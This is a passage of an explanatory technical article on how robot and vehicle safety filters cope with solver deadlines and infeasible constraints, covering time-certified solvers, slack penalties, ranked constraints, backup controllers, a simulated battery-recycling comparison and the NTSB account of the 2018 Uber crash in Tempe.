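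The inner loop can also fail, as it did on about 2 percent of the problems from the real track and up to 4 percent in simulation. When it failed, the car followed the rest of its previous plan, shifted forward by one time step, which worked well in the experiments. Numerow and colleagues proved that the next problem stays solvable after a limited number of consecutive failures if disturbances are small enough. An anytime-feasible method therefore needs an acceptable plan to start from, and it has none if the nurse has just made every plan unacceptable.

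### Solvers with a proven limit on their work

Most solvers let the user set a maximum number of iterations to ensure that they stop. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025) call this "cheating" in *EIQP*, because it does not guarantee the quality of the answer. They ask for an execution-time certificate, which guarantees that before the deadline the solver will either return an answer of a stated accuracy or report that the problem is infeasible. Dinh's tests of solvers for legged robots do not provide this guarantee, because they report the time within which 99 percent of runs finished. A robot that solves 1,000 problems a second would exceed that time about ten times a second.

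EIQP, the solver that Wu and colleagues built, works in three steps:

1. It adds two numbers, τ and κ, to the equations that describe the best answer. The enlarged equations can always be solved as closely as desired, even if the original problem is infeasible.
2. It runs a fixed number of iterations, each of which reduces the remaining error by the same proportion.
3. It compares the two numbers. If the original problem has a solution, κ shrinks towards zero and τ does not, and if it has none, the reverse happens. The solver therefore reports infeasibility when τ < κ, and otherwise divides its result by τ to get the answer.

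For n constraints and a permitted error of ε, the number of iterations, rounded up, is

N = log((n + 1)/ε) / −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1))

With 99 constraints and an error of one in a million, N is 436. The formula doesn't depend on the robot's state, so N is the same whether the robot is standing still or falling over. Ordinary solvers of the same family usually need fewer than 50 iterations, but they don't guarantee an iteration count and sometimes fail to converge. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (2025) notes that the certified times of earlier solvers were typically longer than the running times of the best uncertified ones.

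EIQP can also be faster on small problems. In a simulated cruise-control task, it took 0.065 milliseconds on average, about a fifth of the time MATLAB's quadprog solver took. It also detected that the problem became infeasible when Wu and colleagues reduced the car's maximum braking from 0.4 to 0.375 times gravity. In a test on random infeasible problems, EIQP detected that every problem was infeasible. Quadprog missed many, and OSQP missed some even when allowed 500,000 iterations. But Wu and colleagues had made these problems infeasible by adding constraints that contradicted existing ones by a full unit, so the test did not include problems that were only barely infeasible.

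The proof limits the number of calculations, and converting that limit into a time requires measurements on a particular processor. Wu and colleagues used a Mac mini and put the limit for the cruise-control task at 0.075 milliseconds. That is little more than one standard deviation (0.008 milliseconds) above their average timing, a thin margin for a worst case. *A Quadratic Programming Algorithm with O(n³) Time Complexity* (2025) says that such certificates apply to computers with predictable timing. On a general-purpose computer, another program can delay the solver at any moment.

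### Exact answers in a few steps

For a filter with one safety constraint and a separate limit on each actuator, Autenrieb and colleagues found a way to compute the correction exactly, apart from rounding, without gradual convergence. Suppose a vehicle needs 1.5 units of braking from two brakes, whose limits are 1 and 0.6, and the proposed command uses neither. The algorithm first adds the limits, which total 1.6. If the vehicle needed 1.7 units, the algorithm would report infeasibility at this step. Since 1.5 is within the total, a solution exists, and the algorithm raises both brakes together until the second reaches its limit of 0.6, for a total of 1.2. It then raises the first brake alone to 0.9, which brings the total to 1.5.

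In general, each actuator moves in the helpful direction at a rate that depends on its strength and on the penalty for using it. The total rises linearly, and its slope changes only where an actuator leaves one limit or reaches the other. Each actuator does each of these at most once, so for n actuators the algorithm passes at most 2n such points.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested this on 2,560 random problems with 4 to 32 actuators. The algorithm solved all 1,920 feasible problems and identified all 640 infeasible ones, even though b exceeded M by only about one part in 100 million in the infeasible problems. One of quadprog's two methods, an interior-point method, failed on seven feasible problems, all near the limit of what the actuators could do. A cart that needs full braking to stop in time is also at that limit, so an ordinary solver may be least reliable when the machine has no margin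 left.

With 32 actuators, the median time was about 0.05 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of quadprog's. These were MATLAB timings, and Autenrieb and colleagues state that the timings do not establish a worst case for flight hardware.

Rounding can still produce a wrong verdict when b is almost equal to M. Autenrieb and colleagues propose a separate check for this, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value. If the whole range is on the safe side, the command is "verified feasible". If the upper end of the range for M − b is negative, the problem is "verified infeasible". Anything else is "unresolved", and the filter could then try the command that sets every actuator to its most helpful limit, which has the best chance of passing. The check distinguishes a numerical failure from a finding of danger, but the algorithm was tested on the 2,560 problems without it.

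### Reusing the last answer

A robot's situation usually changes little in a fiftieth of a second, so the constraints that limited the last command will probably limit the next one. A filter can therefore guess that the same constraints are active, meaning that the best command lies exactly on their boundaries, and calculate the command with a formula. It then tests this guess with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The command must satisfy all the other constraints, and each active constraint must be holding the command away from u₀. If the command passes, it is the best one and the filter needs no search.

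Mestres and colleagues used this method in a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, and the filter needed a full search in only 8 of 3,000 cycles. The method assumes that a solution exists, so they added slack variables in this simulation to ensure one.

Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, built a similar filter for a real robot, a Unitree G1. An operator in a virtual-reality headset moves the robot's arms to work one of two neighbouring switches, and the filter keeps the tool at least 5 centimetres from the other. It runs at a nominal 50 cycles per second, so it has about 20 milliseconds to do the following:

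1. Build the constraints from the arm's current position and a fixed model of the scene. If the geometry fails a check, hold the arm still.
2. If the operator's command already satisfies every constraint, accept it unchanged.
3. Otherwise, calculate a command from the last set of active constraints and accept it if it passes the KKT tests.
4. If that fails and the operator's command breaks only the joints' own limits, clip it to those limits and apply the same tests.
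5. If no command has passed, give the full problem to a background solver and hold the arm for this cycle.

The control loop never waits for the background solver. When the solver finishes, step 3 of a later cycle uses the new set of active constraints from its answer. The loop never sends the answer directly, because the arm may have moved in the meantime.

Because the constraints are straight-line approximations, the filter also checks each accepted command by calculating where the arm would end up and testing the true distances there. If the full movement fails, it tries a half, a quarter and an eighth of it. If all four fail, the filter resends the joint positions it last commanded and tries again in the next cycle. This keeps the arm where it is, but it would not stop a cart controlled by speed commands, because repeating the last speed would keep the cart rolling.

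Liu and colleagues tested the filter in 12 rounds with unpowered switches, and the robot never operated the wrong one. Of the 22,516 cycles that produced a candidate command, 71.4 percent used the operator's own command, 18.6 percent reused the active constraints and 10.1 percent clipped the command. The background solver ran only 180 times, succeeded every time and never took more than 2.5 milliseconds. Even with this fast solver, the full control loop exceeded its 20-millisecond limit 461 times.

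The filter held the arm 158 times, and 148 of these holds lasted no more than two cycles. The longest lasted 61 seconds because the tool had moved past the edge of the modelled switch box, where the geometry check in step 1 could not handle its position. Because the arm stayed still, the check failed 3,069 times in a row, until the operator ordered the arm back to its starting pose. The schedule avoided waiting for a solver, as intended, but it set no limit on how long the arm could go without an acceptable command.

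### When no command is safe

An optimizer with a proven time limit will answer within that limit, but the answer may be that no correction works. The drone simulations in *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight* include a fallback command for this case, but the safety guarantee does not cover it. Such cases are rarer if the drone takes obstacles into account sooner, flies more slowly or has stronger motors.

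An early answer gives the controller time to use a backup command, and designers should reserve that time when they choose the size of the problem. Wu and colleagues also ran EIQP on a simulated AFTI-16 aircraft with a 50-millisecond cycle. When the controller planned 20 steps ahead, the solver took 47.6 milliseconds, which met the deadline but left only 2.4 milliseconds for anything else. Planning 10 steps ahead took 8.7 milliseconds and left 41.3. The longer plan reduced the average control cost by only about 0.2 percent and slightly violated the constraints, which the shorter plan satisfied.

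## What should a controller do when no allowed action satisfies the constraint?

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a tree falls across the road 30 metres ahead. The car can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33.3 metres to stop. If there is no room to steer around the tree, no allowed command satisfies the constraint "do not hit the tree". A filter that treats this constraint as absolute will correctly report that its problem is infeasible.

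The car should still brake as hard as it can. After 30 metres of full braking its speed is √(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) ≈ 6.3 metres per second, which cuts the energy of the impact by 90 percent. Half braking would cut it by only 45 percent. If the filter instead passes on the planner's command to keep cruising, the car hits the tree at full speed. A half-second delay before braking uses up 10 metres of road and doubles the impact speed to 12.6 metres per second.

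A controller can arrive at full braking either by searching for the command that violates the constraint least or by switching to a response that engineers prepared and checked before the emergency.

### Breaking the constraint as little as possible

What an optimizer does with a slack variable depends on the form and size of the price for breaking the constraint. Take a proposed command u₀ = 0 and a constraint u ≥ 1. With slack s and price ρ, the problem becomes:

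minimize u² + ρs subject to u + s ≥ 1 and s ≥ 0

At u = 1, lowering u slightly reduces the first term by 2 per unit and increases the second by ρ per unit. If ρ is 2 or more, lowering u does not reduce the total, so the optimizer returns u = 1 and s = 0, just as it would with an absolute constraint. If ρ is 1, it returns u = 0.5 and s = 0.5, which violates the constraint by half a unit even though u = 1 would have satisfied it.

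Many controllers charge for the square of the violation instead, because smooth functions are easier to optimize. Minimizing u² + ρs² gives

s = 1/(1 + ρ)

The violation is 0.5 when ρ is 1 and 0.01 when ρ is 99, and no finite ρ brings it to zero. A small enough violation always adds very little penalty, because squaring a small number makes it much smaller.

A penalty is exact if the optimizer satisfies the constraint whenever an allowed action does. A linear penalty is exact when its weight exceeds the constraint's Lagrange multiplier (2 in the example), which is the rate at which the lowest achievable objective value would fall if the constraint were loosened. The usual reference for this condition in predictive control is *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000).

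The penalty weight ρ also matters when the constraint is impossible to satisfy. To stop in 30 metres, the car would have to brake at 6.67 metres per second squared, but its limit is 6. Suppose the optimizer minimizes a² + ρs, where a is the braking applied and s is the shortfall from 6.67. The solution is a = ρ/2, up to the limit of 6. If ρ is 6, the car brakes at half strength and hits the tree at 14.8 metres per second. It brakes fully only if ρ is at least 12.

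A very large slack penalty makes a solver's arithmetic less reliable. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* warns that a large linear term may do harm, while a small one may lose exactness. Morton and colleagues suggest a default of 1,000 for robots, whose multipliers were often 1 or less in their benchmarks. In a broader collection of difficult test problems, 1,000 was enough for only half, and a million was enough for 89 percent. They consider rounding a concern above about 100 million. Another approach is to keep the multipliers small. The driving controller in *From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) scales the weights on its tracking goals to sum to one, which keeps the multipliers from exceeding a fixed slack penalty.

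Some constraints should have no slack. If an optimizer may violate the equations of motion, it can return a torque and an acceleration that are inconsistent, and the robot will not move as planned. For their miniature race cars, Numerow and colleagues made the limits on torque and steering absolute, because a motor cannot exceed its maximum torque, but they allowed slack in the track boundary constraint, because a car can physically cross the boundary.

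#### When several constraints conflict

Linear and squared penalties also distribute violations differently. Suppose one constraint requires u ≤ 0 and another requires u ≥ 1. With linear penalties, the optimizer satisfies the constraint with the larger weight exactly and violates only the other. With squared penalties, it chooses a value between 0 and 1, which violates both constraints. If the weights are equal, that value is u = 0.5.

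With squared penalties, a solver can violate even constraints that were not in conflict, because many small violations can add up to a smaller penalty than one large one. Morton and colleagues tested this on control problems for a humanoid robot by tightening a single constraint until it contradicted the others. Their solver, which uses linear penalties, violated one constraint, with a total violation of 2.5. DAQP, in a mode that uses squared penalties, violated 28, with a total violation of 147. A similar mode of ProxQP violated 29 constraints and also the equations of motion.

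Splitting a violation is sometimes reasonable. A robot arm squeezed between two people might do better to come 2 centimetres too close to each than 4 centimetres too close to one. But a designer should choose this deliberately rather than get it as a side effect of a smooth cost function.

Building slack into the solver also made it faster. On the impossible humanoid problems, Morton and colleagues' solver returned a command in 0.18 milliseconds on average from a cold start. Ordinary ProxQP took more than 90 milliseconds to report that no solution existed, even though it reused its previous answer. The control loop allowed 1 millisecond per cycle. The car in the example would travel almost 2 metres in 90 milliseconds.

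#### What counts as a small violation

The action with the least violation depends on how violation is measured, and a poor measure can reverse the ranking of actions. Suppose the car's planner represents the tree as a forbidden strip 2 metres deep that the car can drive through, and measures violation by the time the car spends inside it. Under full braking, the car enters the strip at 6.3 metres per second and takes about 0.39 seconds to cross. At full speed, it crosses in 0.1 seconds. An optimizer that minimizes time in the strip will therefore not brake.

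Impact speed or impact energy would be a much better measure here. For a robot that must keep its distance from a person, the deepest intrusion may matter more than the total. The designer has to identify what causes the damage and penalize it directly, because the optimizer will reduce whatever is penalized, even when that increases the damage.

### Choosing which rule to break

A conflict between constraints often forces a choice between different kinds of harm. Morton and colleagues give the example of a robot backed into a corner while an obstacle moves towards it. If violating the wall constraint carries the larger penalty, the robot stays inside its workspace and collides with the obstacle, but if the collision carries the larger penalty, the robot leaves the workspace. The solver works equally well either way, so somebody has to decide which outcome is preferable.

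Prices are an awkward way to express such a decision if the designer really means "never trade the first rule for the second". Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, rank the constraints instead. Their example is a self-driving car that should avoid collisions, stay on the road and obey the speed limit, in that order. The controller works down the ranking:

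1. It considers only the commands that satisfy the top constraint, and finds the smallest violation of the second constraint that any of them allows.
2. It fixes that violation as an allowance, then finds the smallest possible violation of the third constraint, and so on.
3. From the commands that remain, it picks the one that best serves the car's ordinary goals.

Suppose the car now has room to swerve. It must move 2 metres left to clear the tree, but the road ends after 1.5 metres. If avoiding collisions ranks first, the car moves exactly 2 metres and leaves the road by half a metre. If staying on the road ranks first, the car moves 1.5 metres and clips the tree.

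When all the constraints are compatible, this method gives the same set of allowed commands as treating them equally. When they conflict, it still returns at least one command if any command satisfies the top constraint. Collision avoidance is a poor choice for the top constraint because sometimes no command satisfies it. The limits of the motors and brakes can go first, with collision avoidance second.

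Each level requires another optimization, which takes time. Arnström and Garofalo adapted the DAQP solver to solve the sequence quickly. In a driving controller, it resolved conflicts among six levels in real time.

#### Can weights imitate a ranking?

Many driving controllers save time by solving a single problem in which higher-ranked rules have much larger weights, such as 100, 10 and 1. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026), Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues at Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, asked when this gives the same answer as the full sequence. Model predictive control (MPC) plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, and then plans again.

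For convex problems, a standard well-behaved kind, they proved that linear penalties can reproduce the ranking if the weights lie in a certain region, which a computer can calculate. Squared penalties cannot reproduce it with any finite weights when relaxing a rule slightly would improve the rest of the objective. The violation shrinks only in proportion to 1/w as the weight w grows, as in the one-variable example.

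Large ratios between the weights turned out to be the wrong goal. Hajieghrary and colleagues calculated suitable weights from driving logs, and in nine of eleven types of driving scenario the weights for safety, law and comfort were nearly equal. In the cases that set a lower limit on the comfort weight, the limit was about 89, whereas the usual rule of thumb set the weight at 10. Even a low-ranked rule must outweigh the objective of making progress, which a designer can easily overlook when concentrating on the gaps between ranks.

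No single set of weights stayed valid through a whole simulated drive, and the median set was valid for only one sampling interval. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest using the weighted problem while a monitor checks it, and returning to the full sequence when the weights appear to have failed, but their monitor caught only some of the failures. If the ranking has to hold in an emergency, it seems safer to run the full sequence despite the extra computation, at least whenever the first solve shows a conflict.

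A strict ranking lets the smallest improvement on a higher rule justify any sacrifice of a lower one, so a car might leave the road to gain a millimetre of clearance from a parked van. One remedy is to put rules of similar importance in the same class, as *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does. The paper compares two trajectories by their worst violation in the highest class that either breaks. In one of its examples, a trajectory with a worst score of 0.35 is preferred to one with 0.40, even though they break different rules. This requires scores that are comparable across rules, so designers must still make some of the judgements that a ranking was meant to avoid.

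### Switching to a response prepared in advance

Searching for the action that violates the constraint least still depends on a solver finishing during the emergency. Preparing a response in advance allows most of the computation to be done before the emergency.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, pairs a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the region from which that controller can recover. Bugs in the complex controller then don't endanger the machine, as long as the simple controller works everywhere in that region and the sensors and decision module detect the region's edge in time.

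For the car, the simple controller could be full braking, and the region is every state in which the distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds the stopping distance. At 20 metres per second, a car whose module checks ten times a second covers 2 metres between checks. The module must therefore switch to braking while the obstacle is at least 35.3 metres away, which is the stopping distance of 33.3 metres plus those 2 metres.

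#### Checking the backup before each step

The recoverable region can be hard to calculate in advance for a complicated machine. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that test it by prediction instead. All three need a backup policy that can bring the machine to a known safe set of states without an accident on the way and keep it there indefinitely. For a car, this could mean braking to a stop.

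Model predictive shielding is the simplest of the three to follow. In each cycle, the filter simulates the proposed command for one interval and then the backup policy until the machine reaches the safe set. If the whole path is safe, the filter sends the proposed command. Otherwise it runs the backup policy, which it found safe from this state in the previous cycle. When the obstacle is 40 metres away, the car may continue for another tenth of a second. At 35 metres the check fails, and the car brakes and stops with 1.7 metres to spare.

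This reasoning requires a backup that is safe in the first cycle and a model that correctly predicts what happens next. The falling tree violates the second condition. Every check passed until it fell, and by the time the filter could detect it, no backup could avoid it. Braking is still the right response, and it is also the command that violates the constraint least, so both approaches result in braking here. But it is now a best effort, with no guarantee of safety.

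A second method, gatekeeper, looks for the longest time the machine can follow its original plan and still switch safely to the backup. This is less restrictive, because a machine may have no safe backup now but have one in three seconds, after it has passed an obstacle. The third method, a backup control barrier function, derives constraints from the predicted backup path, and an optimizer adjusts the proposed command to satisfy them.

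Kim and colleagues simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a refuge at the side. An obstacle as wide as the hallway came through repeatedly at 3 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, and the backup policy was to drive into the refuge. Gatekeeper kept the robot's original controller active for 87.5 percent of the steps, and the robot reached its goal. The share was 55.3 percent with model predictive shielding and 28.8 percent with the barrier method, and neither robot reached its goal because each kept returning to the refuge. In a simulated highway test, all three cars reached their goals, but only the one using gatekeeper avoided unnecessary lane changes.

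These are averages over five trials, and they compare when a filter should switch to a backup, not which backup is best. Gatekeeper's freedom also carries a risk, because it certified an average of six seconds of driving before a switch, so its predictions had to be right for longer. If the obstacle had changed speed during that time, the robot might have had no safe backup. Checking again frequently would reduce this risk but not remove it.

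#### Keeping the last safe plan

A filter can compute and save a new backup plan in every cycle instead of following one fixed backup policy. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, call this a predictive safety filter. Its optimizer plans N steps ahead, keeping the first command as close as possible to the proposed one. Every step must satisfy the constraints, and the plan must end in a terminal set, where a simple controller is known to keep the machine safe.

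Suppose N is 20 and the filter finds a plan in cycle 100. It sends the first command and saves the rest. If no 20-step plan exists in cycle 101, the filter follows the remaining 19 steps of the old plan, which still lead to the terminal set. If none exists in cycle 102 either, 18 steps remain. The filter can continue until cycle 120, when the machine is in the terminal set and the simple controller takes over. If a full plan becomes available before then, the filter returns to normal.

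Wabersich and Zeilinger proved that this keeps the machine safe with a chosen probability, under three main conditions:

- The first problem must have a solution.
- The terminal set must exist, along with a controller that keeps the machine safe inside it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) also makes the filter's guarantee conditional on such a set.
- The error in the model must be small enough, and the machine must be able to correct small deviations from its plan.

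To allow for model error, the filter tightens the constraints more at each step of the plan. In a simulated example, a pendulum had to learn to swing upright without passing 185 degrees. With the settings used, the safety margin grew from zero at the first step to about 38 percent of the limit at the twentieth. The pendulum broke a constraint when it learned without the filter, but with the filter it learned the task in eight attempts, or about 30 seconds, and never broke one.

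A saved plan also helps when the solver merely runs out of time, but the guarantee is then weaker. The proof for an imperfect model assumes that the filter corrects for drift by solving the shorter problem again in each cycle. A filter that has run out of time can only replay the old commands, and the machine drifts further from the plan with each one. Numerow and colleagues' race cars replayed old plans in this way. Their terminal set was a complete, precalculated lap of the track, so a plan could end with the car still racing.

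#### Combining a backup with slack

A predictive safety filter has no safe plan to store if the machine starts in a bad state or an unexpected push puts it in one. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) adds a recovery mechanism for these cases. The filter first calculates the smallest slack that makes its problem solvable, then finds the command nearest to the proposed one under the loosened constraints. Minimizing the violation at one instant does not by itself return the machine to safety, so the method also aims to bring it back to states where the filter needs no slack.

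Another way to have a backup ready is to compute it on separate hardware. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a stopping trajectory as one of three fallbacks for a planner that times out. A second controller can compute this trajectory while the main planner is still running, so a slow planner does not delay the stop.

Some designs use several fallbacks in order. When a robot in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) has no admissible action, it first makes a safe stop, then tries reversing to its last good state, then plans again with more candidate actions, and finally asks a person to take control. The stop must be safe in every state where the robot is allowed to operate, and engineers verify this in advance. Since a stop that always succeeds needs no backup, the other three steps make more sense as ways to get the robot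 moving again once it has stopped.

### Shields for formal rules

Some safety rules concern sequences of events rather than distances or speeds. For example, a warehouse robot's rule might be "never run out of battery away from the charger". A shield is a runtime safety mechanism that enforces such a rule, written in formal logic, by overriding actions that would make the rule impossible to keep.

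A program builds a shield from a simplified model of the robot and its surroundings. It marks the states that break the rule, then keeps marking states from which the robot could be forced into a marked state, until there are none left to add. The unmarked states form the winning region, where the robot always has an action that keeps the rule, whatever the surroundings do. At runtime, the shield allows only actions that keep the robot in this region.

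Suppose each move uses one unit of charge. The robot is in the winning region if it has at least as many units as there are moves to the charger. Moving away uses one unit and adds one move to the return trip, so the shield allows it only when the robot has at least two units to spare. A robot with 6 units that is 5 moves from the charger may move towards it but not away, because moving away would leave it 6 moves from the charger with only 5 units.

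The shield guarantees that the rule holds forever only if the robot starts in the winning region and the model is correct. If the battery suddenly loses 2 units, the robot is outside that region, with 4 units left and 5 moves to go, and every action ends in a violation. A shield that only lists the safe actions will return an empty list, just as an optimizer reports infeasibility.

The designer can prepare for this. The shield could choose the action that leaves the robot closest to the charger, or follow a fallback rule such as stopping where the robot does not block an aisle. Some shields allow any action whose chance of keeping the rule is close enough to that of the best action. At least one action is then always allowed, but the shield guarantees only that the robot's chance of keeping the rule is nearly as good as it could be.

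### Four fallbacks in a battery-handling simulation

Most studies of safety filters test a single fallback, so they can't show whether another would have worked better. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song et al., 2026) compared four fallbacks using the same robot, safety rule and starting conditions.

In their simulation, a robot arm carries a conductive object past a charged battery. The object can cause a short circuit if it comes close to both terminals at once, but being close to only one is harmless. OpenVLA, an AI model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements, controls the arm. Cao and colleagues kept the model frozen, so it could not learn from the filter's interventions. They placed the terminals 50 millimetres apart, directly on the arm's route and at the height where it carries objects.

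The main rule, which they call the conjunctive rule, rejects a movement if the filter predicts that the object will come within 20 millimetres of both terminals during the next three steps. The filter then does one of the following:

- **Holding** cancels the arm's movement through space.
- **Retreat** moves the object in the allowed direction that gains the most clearance.
- **Barrier projection** looks for the smallest change to the proposed movement that keeps enough clearance.
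- **Sampled search** tries a fixed list of alternatives, starting with those closest to the proposed movement, and takes the first that passes.

Each fallback ran in 192 episodes with matching random seeds. "Hazard" is the share of episodes in which the object came within 20 millimetres of both terminals at least once.

| Response to a rejected movement | Hazard | Task success | Steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
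| Retreat | 0.016 | 0.427 | 2.0% |
| Holding | 0.036 | 0.146 | 20.6% |
| Barrier projection | 0.141 | 0.469 | 1.7% |
| Sampled search | 0.219 | 0.500 | 3.5% |
| No filter | 0.269 | 0.448 | – |

Retreat performed best overall. It left a hazard in 3 of 192 episodes, compared with 27 for barrier projection, and the arm completed its task almost as often as with no filter. The two methods that stayed closer to the proposed movement had slightly higher success rates than retreat, but the differences were not statistically significant.

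Holding reduced the number of successful episodes by about two-thirds and was no safer than retreating. The rejection rate suggests that holding failed because the filter kept rejecting similar movements. An arm that stays still sees nearly the same image in the next step, so the model probably proposes nearly the same movement again. Retreating changes the image, so the model may propose a different movement.

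#### Why the smallest correction left more hazard

Like many safety filters, barrier projection changes the proposed command as little as possible. Here that command was moving the object toward the terminals. A small correction makes the object approach more slowly or slide along the edge of the forbidden region, but it doesn't move the object away.

If h₀ is the current clearance beyond the 20-millimetre margin, the corrected movement must leave at least (1 − α)h₀. With α = 0.5, an object with 8 millimetres to spare may go down to 4 in the next step, then 2, then 1. In theory it never enters the margin, but it spends a long time just outside, where a small prediction error can put it inside. For example, the filter assumes that the object does not rotate, but a turning carton can reach further towards the terminals.

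Cao and colleagues tested this explanation by raising α from 0.5 to 0.9, which lets the projection use up more of its clearance in each step. The hazard rate under a second version of the rule rose from 0.109 to 0.177, as the explanation predicts. Sending sampled search straight to the boundary changed the rate only slightly, from 0.324 to 0.297, so the support comes mainly from the projection test.

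The size of the margin probably also matters. In the main test, the filter's margin and the distance that counted as a hazard were both 20 millimetres, so an object at the edge of the allowed region was also at the edge of the hazard. In another test, where the battery's position changed each episode, one version of the rule used a 30-millimetre margin for the pair of terminals. Sampled search then had a hazard rate of 0.026, much closer to retreat's 0.005, and a success rate of 0.745, compared with 0.703 for retreat. The layouts also differed, so the margin may not be the only cause, but the result suggests that a small correction can be reasonable if the boundary is well away from the hazard.

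In 9.0 percent of barrier projection's interventions, no direction gave enough clearance, so the filter fell back on holding the arm still. The results suggest that retreating would have been better wherever the arm had room to do so.

#### How far the result extends

The choice of fallback mattered more than the form of the rule. Cao and colleagues also tried a rule that kept the object away from each terminal separately, and another that combined the two ideas. With a suitable margin for each, all three rules gave nearly the same balance of success and hazard under retreat. Under every rule, holding prevented far more episodes from succeeding than retreat did, and the two smaller corrections left more hazard.

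Retreat also worked best for a second version of OpenVLA, which carried a bowl. Under the rule with separate margins, retreat reduced the hazard rate from 0.094 without a filter to 0.062, while holding, sampled search and barrier projection left it unchanged. On a bench with three batteries, retreat with the same rule reduced the rate from 0.073 to 0.010 without lowering task success.

These results call for caution because the experiment was a simulation that didn't model electricity, and it defined the hazard by distance rather than by an actual short circuit. The filter also received exact positions from the simulator. When Cao and colleagues gave it a wrong estimate of the object's size, with a typical error of 10 millimetres, the hazard rate under retreat rose from 0.016 to 0.120 for the rule with separate margins. The barrier projection had no formal safety proof, and because it was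 an approximate, local method, a better optimizer might have done better.

The result applies most clearly to hazards that depend on distance, where moving away reduces the danger. Holding still might be better for an arm carrying an open container of acid, which a quick retreat could spill. Some machines cannot retreat safely. The car in front of the fallen tree cannot reverse its motion in 30 metres, and a robot holding one end of a stretcher cannot back away without pulling the patient with it.

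## What happened when deployed machines could not complete a safe response?

A fallback, which is what a machine does when it cannot carry on normally, may work in a simulation but fail on a real street because it relies on conditions that the simulation supplied. Public records describe the fallbacks that designers chose for four deployed systems: an Uber test car, a Cruise robotaxi, the F-16 fighter and a family of insulin pumps. The fallback made things worse in one of the cars and did almost nothing to help in the other, but the fallbacks in the aircraft and the pumps have mostly worked.

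### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had equipped with experimental self-driving software struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains what the software did in each second before the impact.

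Uber's software had to avoid collisions without braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second. The car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, so a collision could be "unavoidable" under Uber's limits when harder braking might still have prevented it.

If avoiding a collision required more than the limits allowed, the software treated the situation as an emergency:

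1. It held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". During this second the software could check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator.
2. If the hazard was still there and braking within the limits could prevent a collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed.
3. If braking within the limits could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually.

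The third step is hard to defend. Hard braking reduces the damage even when it can't prevent the crash, as with the car and the fallen tree, but Uber's software braked hard only if that would prevent the crash. A slightly worse emergency could therefore lead to much gentler braking.

Uber was worried about false alarms. Experimental software often detects hazards that don't exist, and a car that brakes suddenly for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. Between September 2016 and the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the test cars were in autonomous mode, although that count doesn't show how many collisions followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be reasonable in a system under development, but it objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake hard when a crash could no longer be avoided.

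In Tempe, the software detected the woman early but did not work out what she was or where she was going:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, because the object was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Unknown object, vehicle or bicycle, changing several times | None, for the same reason |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around it |
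| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Hold back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sound an alert and plan a gradual slowdown |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The operator was the main safeguard in an emergency, but her phone was streaming a television show and she looked up only about a second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond, while the software's alert left only 0.2 seconds. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing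 factors.

Removing the one-second delay would not have helped much by itself. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within both limits, would have lowered the impact speed from 39 mph to about 35 mph. If braking could have built up four times as fast, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

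Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash, but Uber had switched it off because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritise between braking commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other 3, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

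Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018. By then it had removed action suppression, and the software braked hard even when this could only make a crash less severe. Braking could build up four times as fast, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and the software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. Each car carried two operators again, as it had until a few months before the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45, so this doesn't show that the new design would work as well at the old speed.

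### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

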